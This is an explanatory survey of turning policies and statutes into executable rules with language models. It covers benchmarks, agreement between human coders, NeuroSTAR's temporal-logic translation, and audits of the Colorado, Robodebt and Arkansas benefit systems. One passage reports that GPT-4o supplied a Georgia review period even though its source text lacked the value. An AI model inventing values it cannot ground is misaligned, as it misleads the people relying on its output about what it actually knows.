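A model compiles the policy into typed rules, then tries to give some of them an executable form that specifies which reading to take, which threshold to apply and which action the assistant must perform. Software checks that action against the tool's declared parameters. If the check fails, for instance because the action names a window the car doesn't have, the compiler drops the executable part and keeps the rule only as advice. When code finds that a draft breaks an executable rule, the assistant must revise the draft, but a second model can dismiss a finding based on an advisory rule.

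The software runs the executable rules on each proposed action before the car carries it out. Suppose the assistant proposes turning on the air conditioning and opening every window to 50%. The software predicts the resulting state, finds that every window would be above the 20% limit, and requires the assistant to close them.

On 30 hidden tasks, with three attempts at each, the assistant solved 24 at least once and 16 all three times. The organisers' baseline solved 20 and 15. The assistant did best where code could look up a fact, such as whether an identifier had appeared in an earlier result. It did worst on ambiguous requests, because code could not determine whether the assistant should have asked the driver a question.

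Turning a rule into advice prevents invalid actions, but it also weakens a requirement that the policy states without qualification. The checks flag nothing on tasks that no compiled rule covers, and a check that crashes also flags nothing. An auditor would therefore need a list of the rules turned into advice and the checks that crashed, as well as the test results.

### Testing fact grounding separately

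Correct rules still produce wrong decisions when they receive wrong facts. The most direct test of fact grounding is to give a model a case description and compare the values it extracts with the correct ones. Another is to keep the rules fixed, change the model that extracts the facts, and see how the final decisions change.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 translate each policy into a logic program once. Smaller models then extracted the facts of each case into a fixed schema, without seeing the policy, and a solver worked out the decision. The researchers also had a model reword every question in six ways: longer, paraphrased, with distracting details, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone and in a frustrated one. Another model checked that the meaning had not changed.

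The first figure in each cell is the share of original questions answered correctly, and the second is the share of reworded ones.

| Model extracting the facts | Airline baggage fees | Income tax | Basketball transfers | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% / 98% | 31% / 29% | 48% / 46% | 96% / 93% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 94% / 93% | 31% / 29% | 50% / 48% | 94% / 93% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 97% / 94% | 31% / 24% | 49% / 47% | 97% / 94% |
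| Granite-4.1 8B | 61% / 62% | 31% / 26% | 36% / 37% | 93% / 90% |

The baggage-fee rules were the same in every row, so the gap between 61% and 100% must come from errors in reading the facts. Granite, the smallest model, recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, so the solver applied the rules correctly but returned the wrong fee. In a tax case, Granite copied $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final result by $1,956.

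By contrast, all four models scored 31% on income tax, with identical scores at each of three levels of difficulty (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to misread exactly the same number of cases, so most of the errors probably come from the shared parts of the pipeline, such as the rules. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that the translated policies have gaps in some domains. Giving the solver hand-checked facts would show whether the rules cause the errors.

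The tax results also show that a system can be stable under rewording and still be inaccurate. With GPT-OSS, accuracy fell by only two points when the wording changed, but the system was wrong more than two thirds of the time with either wording. Rewording tests reveal fragile fact extraction but are unlikely to reveal a wrong rule.

Separating extraction from reasoning helped a great deal on baggage fees. GPT-OSS scored 38% when it was given the whole policy and answered directly, and 27% when the questions were reworded. On workplace conduct, the separation made almost no difference, because the hard part was judging whether a message described misconduct. Granite wrongly flagged a reminder that vape pens were against the rules, treating a warning about drug use as an admission of it.

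The solver also revealed a gap in the airline policy. It found two or three permissible answers for 94 of the 300 baggage questions, because the policy does not specify which of several bags travels free. The researchers added an instruction to choose the cheapest result, which is reasonable but is not part of the policy.

Extraction is much easier when the facts are already in structured form. Bhat and colleagues found no extraction errors in about 14,600 tool calls, where the system could read the names and values directly.

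### What a passed suite covers

If a tester draws requests at random from real traffic and knows the right answer to each, a clean result limits the likely error rate. After n passes and no failures, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

`1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n`

If 300 randomly chosen requests produce no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 1%. Random requests can still miss rare situations. If one request in a thousand involves denied boarding, there is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 contains none. Hand-picked tests can target these situations and requests that fall exactly on a deadline, but their pass rate does not estimate how often the system will be wrong in use.

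A tester also needs to know which parts of the policy the tests cover. Counting only the rules tested can be misleading. If the pipeline omits the denied-boarding sentence, tests of the two remaining refund rules cover 100% of the rules but only two of the policy's three sentences.

To measure how much of the policy the tests cover, a reviewer lists the policy's requirements before looking at the rules, then links each requirement to at least one case that complies with it and one that violates it. A requirement that lacks either case is a gap in the tests, and trying to write the missing case often exposes a missing rule.

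Some software shows how a policy's text and its rules are linked. AWS's fidelity report divides the source document into numbered statements and shows which rules are based on each one, so that a subject expert can look for gaps without reading formal logic. AWS announced this kind of link in February 2026 in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*. Zwerdling and colleagues provide a review screen that marks the parts of a policy not yet assigned to any tool.

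Software can leave requirements off such a list, so a better measure compares the passages it selects with those marked by people. In Zwerdling and colleagues' test, GPT-4o found 77% of the passages that people had linked to the tools. Its combined score for finding the right passages and avoiding wrong ones fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers appended unrelated retail policies to the document.

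Datla and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with a pipeline that produced at least one rule for 55% of the marked passages in the EU AI Act and for 71% to 76% in the other three documents. A passage counted even if its rule was wrong. When they compared the rules with human versions field by field, the average similarity was only 0.24 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that difference may be wording, but a test suite built on those rules could cover most of the policy's passages and still test the wrong requirements.

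## How far human translators and reviewers agree

Two people may write different rules from the same text, so a model's rules can differ greatly from a human version and still be right. Most evaluations nevertheless use human-written rules or human judgments as the standard, and these can be wrong. For example, Yu and colleagues' hand-written rule on basic economy tickets had the same fault as the compiled rule. To interpret a model's score against a human reference, a reader needs to know how closely a second person would have matched that reference.

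### Three coders and the Australian Copyright Act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to turn parts of the Australian Copyright Act into formal rules. In the first week, the coders worked on four exceptions that permit "fair dealing" with a protected work for purposes such as research or news reporting. They could not communicate with each other. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. Each coder had up to 7.5 hours a week.

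The basic unit of their formal language is the atom, a named statement that is true or false, like `denied_boarding` in the refund rules. The researchers measured similarity by dividing the number of atoms two coders shared by the average number the two had written. They did the same for rules. A program compared the names as text.

Rule similarity is a very strict measure. If one coder writes `denied_boarding → refund` and another writes `boarding_refused → refund`, the two rules mean the same thing and share one of their two atoms. Their atom similarity is 50%, but their rule similarity is 0%.

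| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Rules as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Atoms after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

For the cleaned versions, the researchers standardised capital letters and verb tenses, removed words such as "the" and repaired rules that the software could not run. In the first week, these mostly cosmetic changes reduced the mismatch in atoms by more than a third.

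Even with agreed terms and cleaned names, two coders shared fewer than 40% of their rules on average. Rules that didn't match could still reflect the same reading of the law. For a right that does not extend to computer programs, one coder added "not a computer program" to the rule's conditions, while another wrote a general rule and an exception that overrides it. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound, but their program counted them as different.

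The meeting probably helped, but the coders encoded different sections in the two weeks, and there were only three of them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how closely another team's coders would agree.

### Style, ambiguity and error

In *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, Sileno and Marino distinguish a translator's ability to interpret a text from skill with the formal notation. Two people who are good at both can still write different rules because they have different habits or the text allows two readings.

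| Cause of the difference | Example from the refund policy | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | One coder writes `denied_boarding`, the other `boarding_refused` | A shared list of terms |
| Ambiguous text | One coder counts a request at exactly 24 hours as on time, the other as late | A decision by someone with authority over the policy |
| Error | One coder leaves out "on a flight that operated" | A comparison with the text |

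A difference in style can become an error when a new case comes up. One of the copyright coders represented the research exception's purpose with a single atom, `purposeOf.researchOrStudy`, while another used eight atoms that separated research from study. Both versions work for someone who is plainly doing one or the other. But an Australian court had considered "research" and "study" separately, so the single atom may be too coarse for a case that depends on the difference. Witt and colleagues recommend starting with small units, which coders can combine later.

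Some of the difficulties came from the Act itself. One provision refers back to "the first-mentioned work", and the reader has to figure out which work that is. Another requires "sufficient acknowledgment" without specifying how much is sufficient. The coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person must interpret them.

Other differences look more like errors. The research exception lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. Two coders wrote these as obligations, but the third wrote them as ordinary statements, which loses the force of "shall". Only one coder's published rules for this provision include the fifth matter, the amount copied, though the others may have covered it elsewhere. A text comparison does not distinguish a missing requirement from a different spelling.

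Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, try to reduce differences in style with a glossary and written guidelines. For example, coders should treat "divorced spouse" as one term, `divorced_spouse`. Each coder also runs the rules on example cases and compares the results with the decisions they would make. This can expose mistakes in the notation, but a coder who has misread the law will probably expect the same wrong answer that the rules give.

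### Fifteen teams and three kinds of debt

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) judged finished software by the advice it gave, so differences in naming did not count. The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists, mostly students, and six law students. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a law student, and the other nine had only one or two computer scientists.

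Each team received the same excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and had up to five hours to build a web tool that told users whether it applied to them. The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, family support payments such as child support, and certain education debts, unless repaying the education debts would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. To test whether the tools did this, the researchers entered imaginary debtors with several kinds of debt.

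Only two of the 15 tools had the right structure, one from the nine computer science teams and one from the six mixed teams. Some tools stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support and never asked about student loans. Several teams believed people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan, and built that into their tools. One participant who read the text this way admitted it "doesn't seem right".

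The law students generally explained the statute correctly, but the code often failed to reflect its meaning. Most wrote outlines of questions for their partners to program. One student did not specify in the outline whether the tool should stop or continue after a "yes", and others never explained how to handle a person with several debts. An outline in structured English can therefore omit details that the program needs.

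In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student asked how the program worked and then wrote instructions with explicit "if" and "else" branches. In the successful computer science team, one member found an explanation from a consumer law organisation and persuaded the other to abandon a wrong reading.

"Undue hardship" was difficult because the phrase leaves room for judgment. Six computer science teams asked users whether it applied to them, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception. Five of the six mixed teams used standards developed by judges but made them stricter to make them easier to program. Many of the law students replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the student loans of people above it.

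Experts can therefore agree with each other and still write rules that don't match the law. If an evaluation used one of these law students' rules as the reference, a model would score higher for being too strict.

The participants were students working for a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and established engineering practices. The students' conditions were closer to those of a small non-profit or a weekend programming event.

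### Cohen's kappa and the second annotator

When people choose between a few labels, they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

`κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)`

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

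Suppose two reviewers label 100 sentences as permissions or prohibitions and agree on 90.

| How each reviewer uses the labels | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 permissions, 50 prohibitions | 90% | 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% | 0.80 |
| 90 permissions, 10 prohibitions | 90% | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 0.44 |

The reviewers agree equally often in both rows, but the second row is weaker evidence that they can tell a permission from a prohibition.

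Habib and colleagues had an independent second annotator label 724 sentences from the access-control datasets by rule type. Agreement with the published labels, measured by kappa, was 0.84 overall and ranged from 0.70 to 0.93 across the four datasets. Kappa was at least 0.87 for prohibitions in every dataset that contained them, but 0.21 for obligations in the conference-system dataset. The published labels for that dataset include only six obligations, so a few disagreements can change kappa a great deal.

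An overall kappa of 0.84 is high, but it measures agreement only on the type of rule. If chance agreement were 40%, the two annotators would have chosen the same type for about 90% of sentences. Under exact-match scoring against the first annotator, the second would then fail on about a tenth of the sentences because of rule type alone. The copyright experiment suggests that the names and conditions in the rules would often differ too.

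Exact match with one annotator therefore partly measures how well a system predicts that person's habits. In Habib and colleagues' later study, for example, a simpler extractor that was given the correct rule types matched the annotation about as often as NGAC-IR did, but it was faithful on 90.3% of sentences, a lower share than NGAC-IR's.

Researchers could make exact-match scores easier to interpret by having a second person encode a sample of the sentences. A model that scores 45% is doing well if the second person scores 50%, but badly if that person scores 95%.

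### Why half of a benchmark had to go

In *NEUROSTAR*, Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) found problems with human-written references while repeating an evaluation of AdaRule, the leading earlier system for translating English into temporal logic. They examined four datasets that pair sentences with formulas and removed 48.43% of the pairs (154 of 318, calculated from their counts).

| Reason for removal | Pairs | Share of all pairs |
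|---|---|---|
| The test pair also appeared in the training data | 76 | 23.9% |
| The sentence allowed two readings of the order of events | 60 | 18.9% |
| The formula was wrong, always true, always false or unsuitable for finite sequences | 18 | 5.7% |

The 48.43% is therefore not a human error rate. The wrong formulas are among the 18 pairs in the last row, and some of those pairs are there only because NeuroSTAR uses a version of temporal logic for finite sequences of events.

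The ambiguous sentences include an instruction to a robot to go first to one place, then to a second place and stay there. If the robot passes through the second place on its way to the first, it has broken the instruction under a strict reading of "first", but under a looser reading it complies as long as it later returns to the second place and stays. The reference formulas consistently used the looser reading, and AdaRule could learn this convention from its training examples. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict reading, but they removed these sentences instead of changing the formulas. They also reworded seven sentences in which a word such as "there" could refer to two places.

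NeuroSTAR starts with four candidate formulas, two from Gemini 3.5 Flash and two from Kimi K2.5. Software converts each one into an automaton, a diagram of the event sequences it accepts, and searches for sequences that some candidates accept and others reject. Kimi then judges whether each sequence fits the original sentence. The models use these judgments to revise their formulas, and the process repeats until the formulas are stable and close in meaning.

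The table shows how often each method produced a formula equivalent to the reference. "Plain prompting" is the average for the same models with five examples and no revision. The first four rows exclude the duplicated and faulty pairs.

| Dataset | AdaRule | Plain prompting | NeuroSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot instructions | 77.6% | 86.2% | 87.8% |
| Synthetic sentences | 78.9% | 76.5% | 75.8% |
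| SpecNL | 92.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| LangNL | 94.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Robot instructions, ambiguous pairs removed | 88.1% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| Synthetic sentences, ambiguous pairs removed | 81.6% | 97.4% | 100% |

On the unambiguous sentences, NeuroSTAR beat AdaRule by 8 and 18 percentage points, but beat plain prompting by only about 3 points. Removing the ambiguous pairs had a larger effect, raising plain prompting's score by 7 points on the robot instructions and 21 points on the synthetic sentences. Many of the apparent translation errors were probably formulas that used the strict reading of words such as "first".

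### The words missing from Virginia's driving law

The benchmark sentences were also much easier than real law. The robot instructions average nine words, while the 108 sections of Virginia's driving code that Saha and colleagues used average 273. All four candidate formulas had the same meaning for 86.7% of the robot instructions but only 25.0% of the driving laws. The researchers take the lower agreement as a sign that the laws are harder to interpret, though a longer text also gives a model more chances to make an ordinary mistake.

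The driving code had no list of terms, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 create one with 352 entries. NeuroSTAR settled on a formula for 107 of the 108 sections. One of those formulas was always true and therefore prohibited nothing.

The researchers found it too slow to compare the other 106 formulas directly with the text, so they checked one violation of each. Software found a shortest sequence of events that broke the formula, and two of the researchers judged whether it also broke the law. A third settled disagreements. The sequence broke the law in 89 of the 106 cases (84%).

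If the example is not a violation, the formula is wrong. But a valid example does not show that the formula is right, because the formula may miss every other violation in the section. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They do not report how often the first two raters disagreed.

The main obstacle was missing vocabulary. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers several kinds of behaviour, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. NeuroSTAR reduced them all to one term and produced a formula that says

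`always not ego_aggressive_driving`

Here "ego" is the car under test. The formula is correct in a sense, but it doesn't define aggressive driving, so that is left to software. It could easily pass the researchers' check, since a car that drives aggressively breaks the law. The list also lacked terms for many distances, speeds and named roads, so the formulas often left out those limits.

Sharing a vocabulary made the Australian coders' work more similar, but agreement between people who share a vocabulary is only weak evidence that it contains the terms needed to express the law. The same is true of agreement between models that share a schema.

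### Reviewers who trusted their partners

A policy expert who reviews machine-written rules often understands the policy but not the notation. The law students in Escher and colleagues' mixed teams similarly knew the statute but could not read their partners' code.

In three of the six mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In another team, a test revealed an error. The computer scientist reran the program with slightly different answers, did not see the error again, and declared that the tool worked. The law student agreed to submit it unchanged.

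One law student noticed that a tool jumped to the wrong question. The computer scientist pointed to the written outline and said any problem must be in the questions. The law student couldn't explain the correction in terms of the outline, so the team left the tool unchanged.

The participants were confident in their tools afterwards, even though most of the tools gave wrong or incomplete advice.

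| Proposed use of the tool | Computer scientists who said yes | Law students who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to the public on a website | 16 of 19 | 4 of 6 |
| Official outcomes of court cases, recorded by clerks | 15 of 19 | 0 of 6 |

The law students relied on a colleague's assurance, not a machine's output, and the study did not compare ways of presenting rules to a reviewer. It therefore cannot show how many errors reviewers would catch in rules written by a language model, or whether they would trust a model more than a colleague.

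Researchers could test how notation affects review by planting errors in a set of rules. One group of reviewers would see the rules in formal notation and another would see them in structured English. Researchers would count the errors each group caught and the correct rules it rejected. To test for overreliance on the solver, they could tell some reviewers that it had found no conflicts, and see whether those reviewers missed more errors.

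Human review improved the rules when An and colleagues vetted the Ryanair policy, but those reviewers had seen some of the test questions.

### Who can settle an ambiguity

Only someone with authority over a policy can settle its ambiguities, so a solver or a vote among models or coders cannot. Who has that authority depends on the kind of policy.

The owner of an internal company policy can choose a reading and rewrite the sentence to match. If the policy is part of a contract with customers, the company can still change the wording for future customers, but it may need a lawyer's advice on what the existing wording promises. If a customer sues, a court may disagree with both the company's reading and the lawyer's.

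Witt and colleagues describe an encoded statutory rule as one interpretation, because only the courts can conclusively decide what an Australian statute means. A study of Queensland's overtaking rules in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) makes the same point about traffic law. Coders cannot ask for a ruling in advance because Australia's federal constitution lets the courts decide only actual disputes.

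According to *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), an authoritative reference exists only for provisions that people have argued over in court. Most encoded statutes therefore have to be compared with somebody's best interpretation.

Even court decisions may not provide a single answer. When Escher and colleagues wrote their study, most US federal appeals courts required debtors to prove three things to show "undue hardship", while two let judges consider all the circumstances. A faithful tool would need the debtor's location to choose a standard. It would also need to leave some cases to a judge, because both standards require judgment about the debtor's circumstances.

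## Audits and failures of deployed rule systems

Governments were turning written rules into software long before language models existed, and some of that software harmed large numbers of people. These cases show who notices a wrong rule once it is in use, how long it takes to correct, and which records investigators lack. Because human programmers did the translating, the cases can't be used to estimate how often a model makes mistakes.

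### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Citron reports in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the Colorado Benefits Management System between September 2004 and April 2007. The system helped decide who received food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Her main evidence is the system's release notes, which describe corrections, so the count probably omits wrong rules that nobody had found.

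| Rule in the software | Difference from the law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with breast or cervical cancer had to meet income and asset limits | Added a condition | Wrongly denied Medicaid |
| Pregnant women had to be in an approved facility | Added a condition | Wrongly denied Medicaid |
| People with past drug problems lost their food stamps | Added a condition | Wrongly ended food stamps |
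| Students could get food stamps without working 20 hours a week | Dropped a condition | False approvals |

A validator or a solver would probably have accepted all four rules, so finding the errors required comparing the rules with the law. The contractor that built the system did not test it for such errors, and the state extended it to every county after a 20-day pilot in a few.

The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. In samples drawn by the state auditor, 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases had at least one error, though these figures don't separate errors caused by wrong rules from those caused by wrong facts. The federal government demanded more than $10 million for overpaid food stamps.

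Programmers did not always fix known errors quickly. A newspaper reported the problem with cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not correct the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and caseworkers entered fictitious data to get past the faults.

Caseworkers reviewed the computer's decisions before they became final, but this did not prevent the errors. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. The system also kept no record of how it reached a decision, so a caseworker who suspected an error could not trace it.

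A 2007 audit of the Texas benefits system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. In California, a class action alleged that software had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they lacked an annual review that no law required. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention.

### Correct code for an unlawful rule

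Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault that nobody could have found by comparing the software with its instructions. Starting in 2015, the scheme searched for welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. It relied on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. Based on that average, she appears to have earned A$500 a fortnight while claiming benefits, although she earned nothing in that period. The government could then demand repayment of money she had been entitled to.

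A program can carry out that calculation perfectly, but the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that averaging, as the government used it, did not produce accurate results. It also found that the scheme broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, explains. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

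The Australian government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister put the number of victims above 500,000 in a statement, perhaps because that figure includes people who received a demand but did not pay. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020.

The fault was known much earlier. The commission heard that officials ignored advice questioning the scheme's legality. People who appealed to a tribunal won many decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia, but the government kept using it on everyone else.

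In Arkansas, the problem was how the state adopted its rule. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using a computer formula instead of nurses to set the hours of home care for disabled Medicaid recipients. Seven recipients sued a year later. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) summarises their claim that the change had cut care by an average of 43%.

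In May 2018, a judge ordered the department to stop using the formula, which by then applied to about 8,000 people, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The department had adopted it without the public notice that state law requires. Davis, in *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, reports that the judge soon held the department in contempt for violating his order. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that the state's supreme court later reversed the contempt finding, five to two, because the department had adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the same formula. These rulings were about notice, so they don't settle whether the software calculated the hours correctly.

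| Fault | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers mistranslated a lawful rule | Colorado's limits for cancer patients | Comparing the code with the law |
| Programmers implemented an unlawful method | Robodebt's income averaging | Comparing the method with the Act |
| The agency adopted a rule without the required procedure | Arkansas's care formula | Checking the notice and approval records |

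If a pipeline had treated the department's instruction to average incomes as the policy, Robodebt could have passed every translation check. A check against the Act could have exposed its conflict with the instruction. No translation check would have revealed the problem in Arkansas, whichever text it used, because the missing notice was not part of the rule's content.

Appeals also can't replace routine checking, since each one usually corrects a single decision. According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw urged agencies to set up quality assurance because fair hearings alone would not make their decisions accurate. Robodebt supports his point, because the method stayed in use despite a long series of successful appeals.

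### Lawyers and programmers on one text

To turn a statute into software, lawyers at French agencies usually write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers then turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. *Catala* reports from interviews at one agency that the specification was often ambiguous or incomplete, so programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. The lawyers also wrote the test cases, but tight budgets limited the number and quality of the tests.

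Catala's designers want lawyers and programmers to work together from the beginning. A programmer writes the code beneath each passage of law while a lawyer watches and raises objections. When they run a test case, a log shows which passage of the statute each value came from. Four two-hour sessions were enough to encode about 15% of a notoriously difficult section of US tax law, which covers profits from selling a home.

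The team also encoded all of France's family benefits, which are based on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. They compared the results with the government's online simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code as well. The code omitted an exception for one-child families in France's overseas territories and wrongly applied the income cap to them. The simulator's developers corrected the mistake after the team reported it.

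The test results had matched despite the missing exception, presumably because no test case involved a family of that kind. The error was in a simulator, and *Catala* does not report whether anyone received the wrong payment.

A small experiment suggests that lawyers would find it hard to certify code. Researchers changed a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to" in the Catala code for a tax rule, then showed the rule and the code to 18 law students with no programming experience. The students had ten minutes to read the code and 15 to ask questions. Seven said they could certify it, but only two of them spotted the mistake. *Catala* calls this result very encouraging after a two-hour session. I put more weight on the five who missed the mistake, though the students were French and did not know the American law.

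Researchers proved the core steps of Catala's compiler, and while attempting the proof they found that the property they first wanted to prove was false. But the compiler people use doesn't run the proved code. The researchers compared the two versions, about 100 lines each, by eye.

Reconstructing a program from the law can also expose choices that its programmers never announced. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani had no access to the official source code for French housing benefits, so in *Rules, Computation and Politics* (2023) they rebuilt the calculation from the law and interviewed the officials who write it. Merigoux (2022) counts six ways of calculating the benefit, four formulas and 80 pages of published calculation details. The three researchers found that programmers had been imprecise, simplified the law and made some of their choices invisible. They also found that errors in the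 published texts were a normal part of administration and that no one had an overview of the whole area of law.

France's tax authority gave researchers access to its income tax software, which is written in a programming language the authority created in 1990. Outsiders can't check how a program applies the law until someone has established what its programming language means. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes how researchers did this precisely for the tax authority's language and built a new compiler, which they use to audit and debug the tax calculation.

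### Language models and food stamp rules

Language models have since begun to do some of this translation, at least in trials. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) reports four experiments by researchers at Georgetown University's Beeck Center and Massive Data Institute. The researchers used models from 2024, mainly GPT-4o, on state rules for Medicaid and SNAP (formerly food stamps).

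In the first experiment, chatbots answered general questions about eligibility, often incompletely. In the second, GPT-4o answered 228 questions with access to the official policy manuals. On a five-point scale, its SNAP answers averaged between 4.2 and 4.8 for accuracy, depending on the state, but only between 1.7 and 3.2 for completeness. One answer about who qualifies in Georgia began with an age range of 53 to 59. The two people who scored the answers were not experts in state policy.

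The third experiment is closest to a pipeline with a schema. People wrote a template of SNAP rules, and the model filled in the values for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the manuals, the model got every income and asset limit wrong. When software searched the manuals and gave it relevant passages, nearly every category was fully correct. One exception was how long Georgia approves benefits before a review. The database lacked the necessary text, but the model filled in a value anyway.

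People had already decided which rules existed, so the third experiment mostly tested whether the model could look up values. In the fourth, the model had to work out the logic and write a program to decide who in Georgia must register for work to receive SNAP. The researchers tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt and a sequence of three steps. The detailed prompt worked best, though its program was only partly correct. The three-step sequence produced a program that did not run.

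| Step | Error in the output |
|---|---|
| Summarise the policy | People aged 51 to 59 had to register, with no mention of exemptions for those who were medically unfit or cared for a child under six |
| Turn the summary into an outline of a program | Every caretaker was exempt, whoever received the care, and "head of household" was missing from the inputs |
| Turn the outline into code | The code used "head of household" without a value and stopped with an error |

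Splitting the work into stages made the result worse in this experiment, whereas it helped in Lahiri's program-verification pipeline. The two used very different models, and Lahiri also used a proof checker, while the Georgetown researchers passed each output to the next step without checking it. Stages make errors easier to locate but create more points where details can be lost. The fourth experiment covered one task in one state and had no test cases written by policy experts, so its results can't be used to estimate an error rate, and newer models might do much better.

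Twelve teams also demonstrated prototypes in a related challenge. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* lists the high error rates of public chatbots among its main conclusions.

### An audit, step by step

Agencies are already using these systems without waiting for better evidence. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state agency that claims its AI system "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. An auditor could test that claim with methods that work whether a person or a model wrote the rules.

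To trace a policy forward into its rules, the auditor samples sentences from the policy, not from the list of rules. For each sentence, the auditor finds the corresponding rule, checks that it means the same thing, and confirms that the version in the engine still has every condition. Finally, the auditor finds a real decision that the rule affected. If hundreds of passengers have been denied boarding and the denied-boarding rule has never affected a refund, something is probably wrong.

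The auditor draws a sample of decisions, including approvals and refusals that nobody appealed. Complaints are a poor substitute, because people rarely complain about money they should not have received. For each decision, the auditor identifies the facts and rules that produced it, finds the policy sentence behind each rule, and checks what gave the organisation the power to impose it. That last check would have exposed Robodebt's lack of legal authority.

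As with test cases, part of the sample should be random and part should target rare or especially harmful cases. The four errors in six Texas cases are enough to show a serious problem, but even if the six had been a random sample, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

**Recompute cases independently.** Citron describes a woman of 60 who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal food stamp rules count her as homeless, but Colorado's system decides that she is not. She can't tell whether the caseworker misunderstood her situation or the software had a wrong rule. An auditor can find out by working out the answer in three ways, without first looking at the system's decision:

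1. Apply the policy to the original evidence, such as her statement.
2. Apply the policy to the facts stored in the system.
3. Run the recorded version of the rules on the stored facts.

| First difference the auditor finds | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Between answers 1 and 2 | The system has the wrong facts |
| Between answers 2 and 3 | The rules misstate the policy |
| Between answer 3 and the actual decision | The engine used another version, malfunctioned or received a manual override |

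If the caseworker had recorded the sister's home as permanent, the first two answers would differ. If the stored facts were right but the rules still classified her as not homeless, the second and third would differ. The auditor should compare the facts as well as the answers, because two mistakes can cancel out.

**Auditors should inspect versions, approvals and overrides.** A rule that was coded correctly can become outdated. Colorado's programmers added cost-of-living changes late, so an auditor needs to know which policy applied on the date of each case. The auditor also checks who approved each interpretation and whether that person had the authority. In Arkansas, this check would have included looking for the public notice.

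Overrides deserve close attention when staff have no official way to make them. The fictitious data in Colorado may have led to the right payment in some cases, but it also left false facts in the file, so an auditor who trusted the file would have concluded that the rules worked.

### What the records must contain

This kind of audit is possible only if the organisation kept the necessary records from the beginning. The Colorado and Texas systems could not produce a history of their decisions on each eligibility condition, although their designers could have built in this feature.

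| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the policy, with the dates it applied | Find the text that governed a case |
| Legal basis, required notices and approvals | Check that the organisation could impose the rule |
| Links between sentences and rules, including sentences without a rule | Find missing and unsupported requirements |
| Every version of the rules, with its author, reviewer, reasons and test results, including failures | See who made each choice and what they knew |
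| The model's version, instructions, schema and unedited output | Separate the model's mistakes from later edits |
| The original evidence and the values taken from it | Check the facts |
| The rules and defaults that determined the outcome, and the notice sent to the person | Explain the decision and check the explanation |
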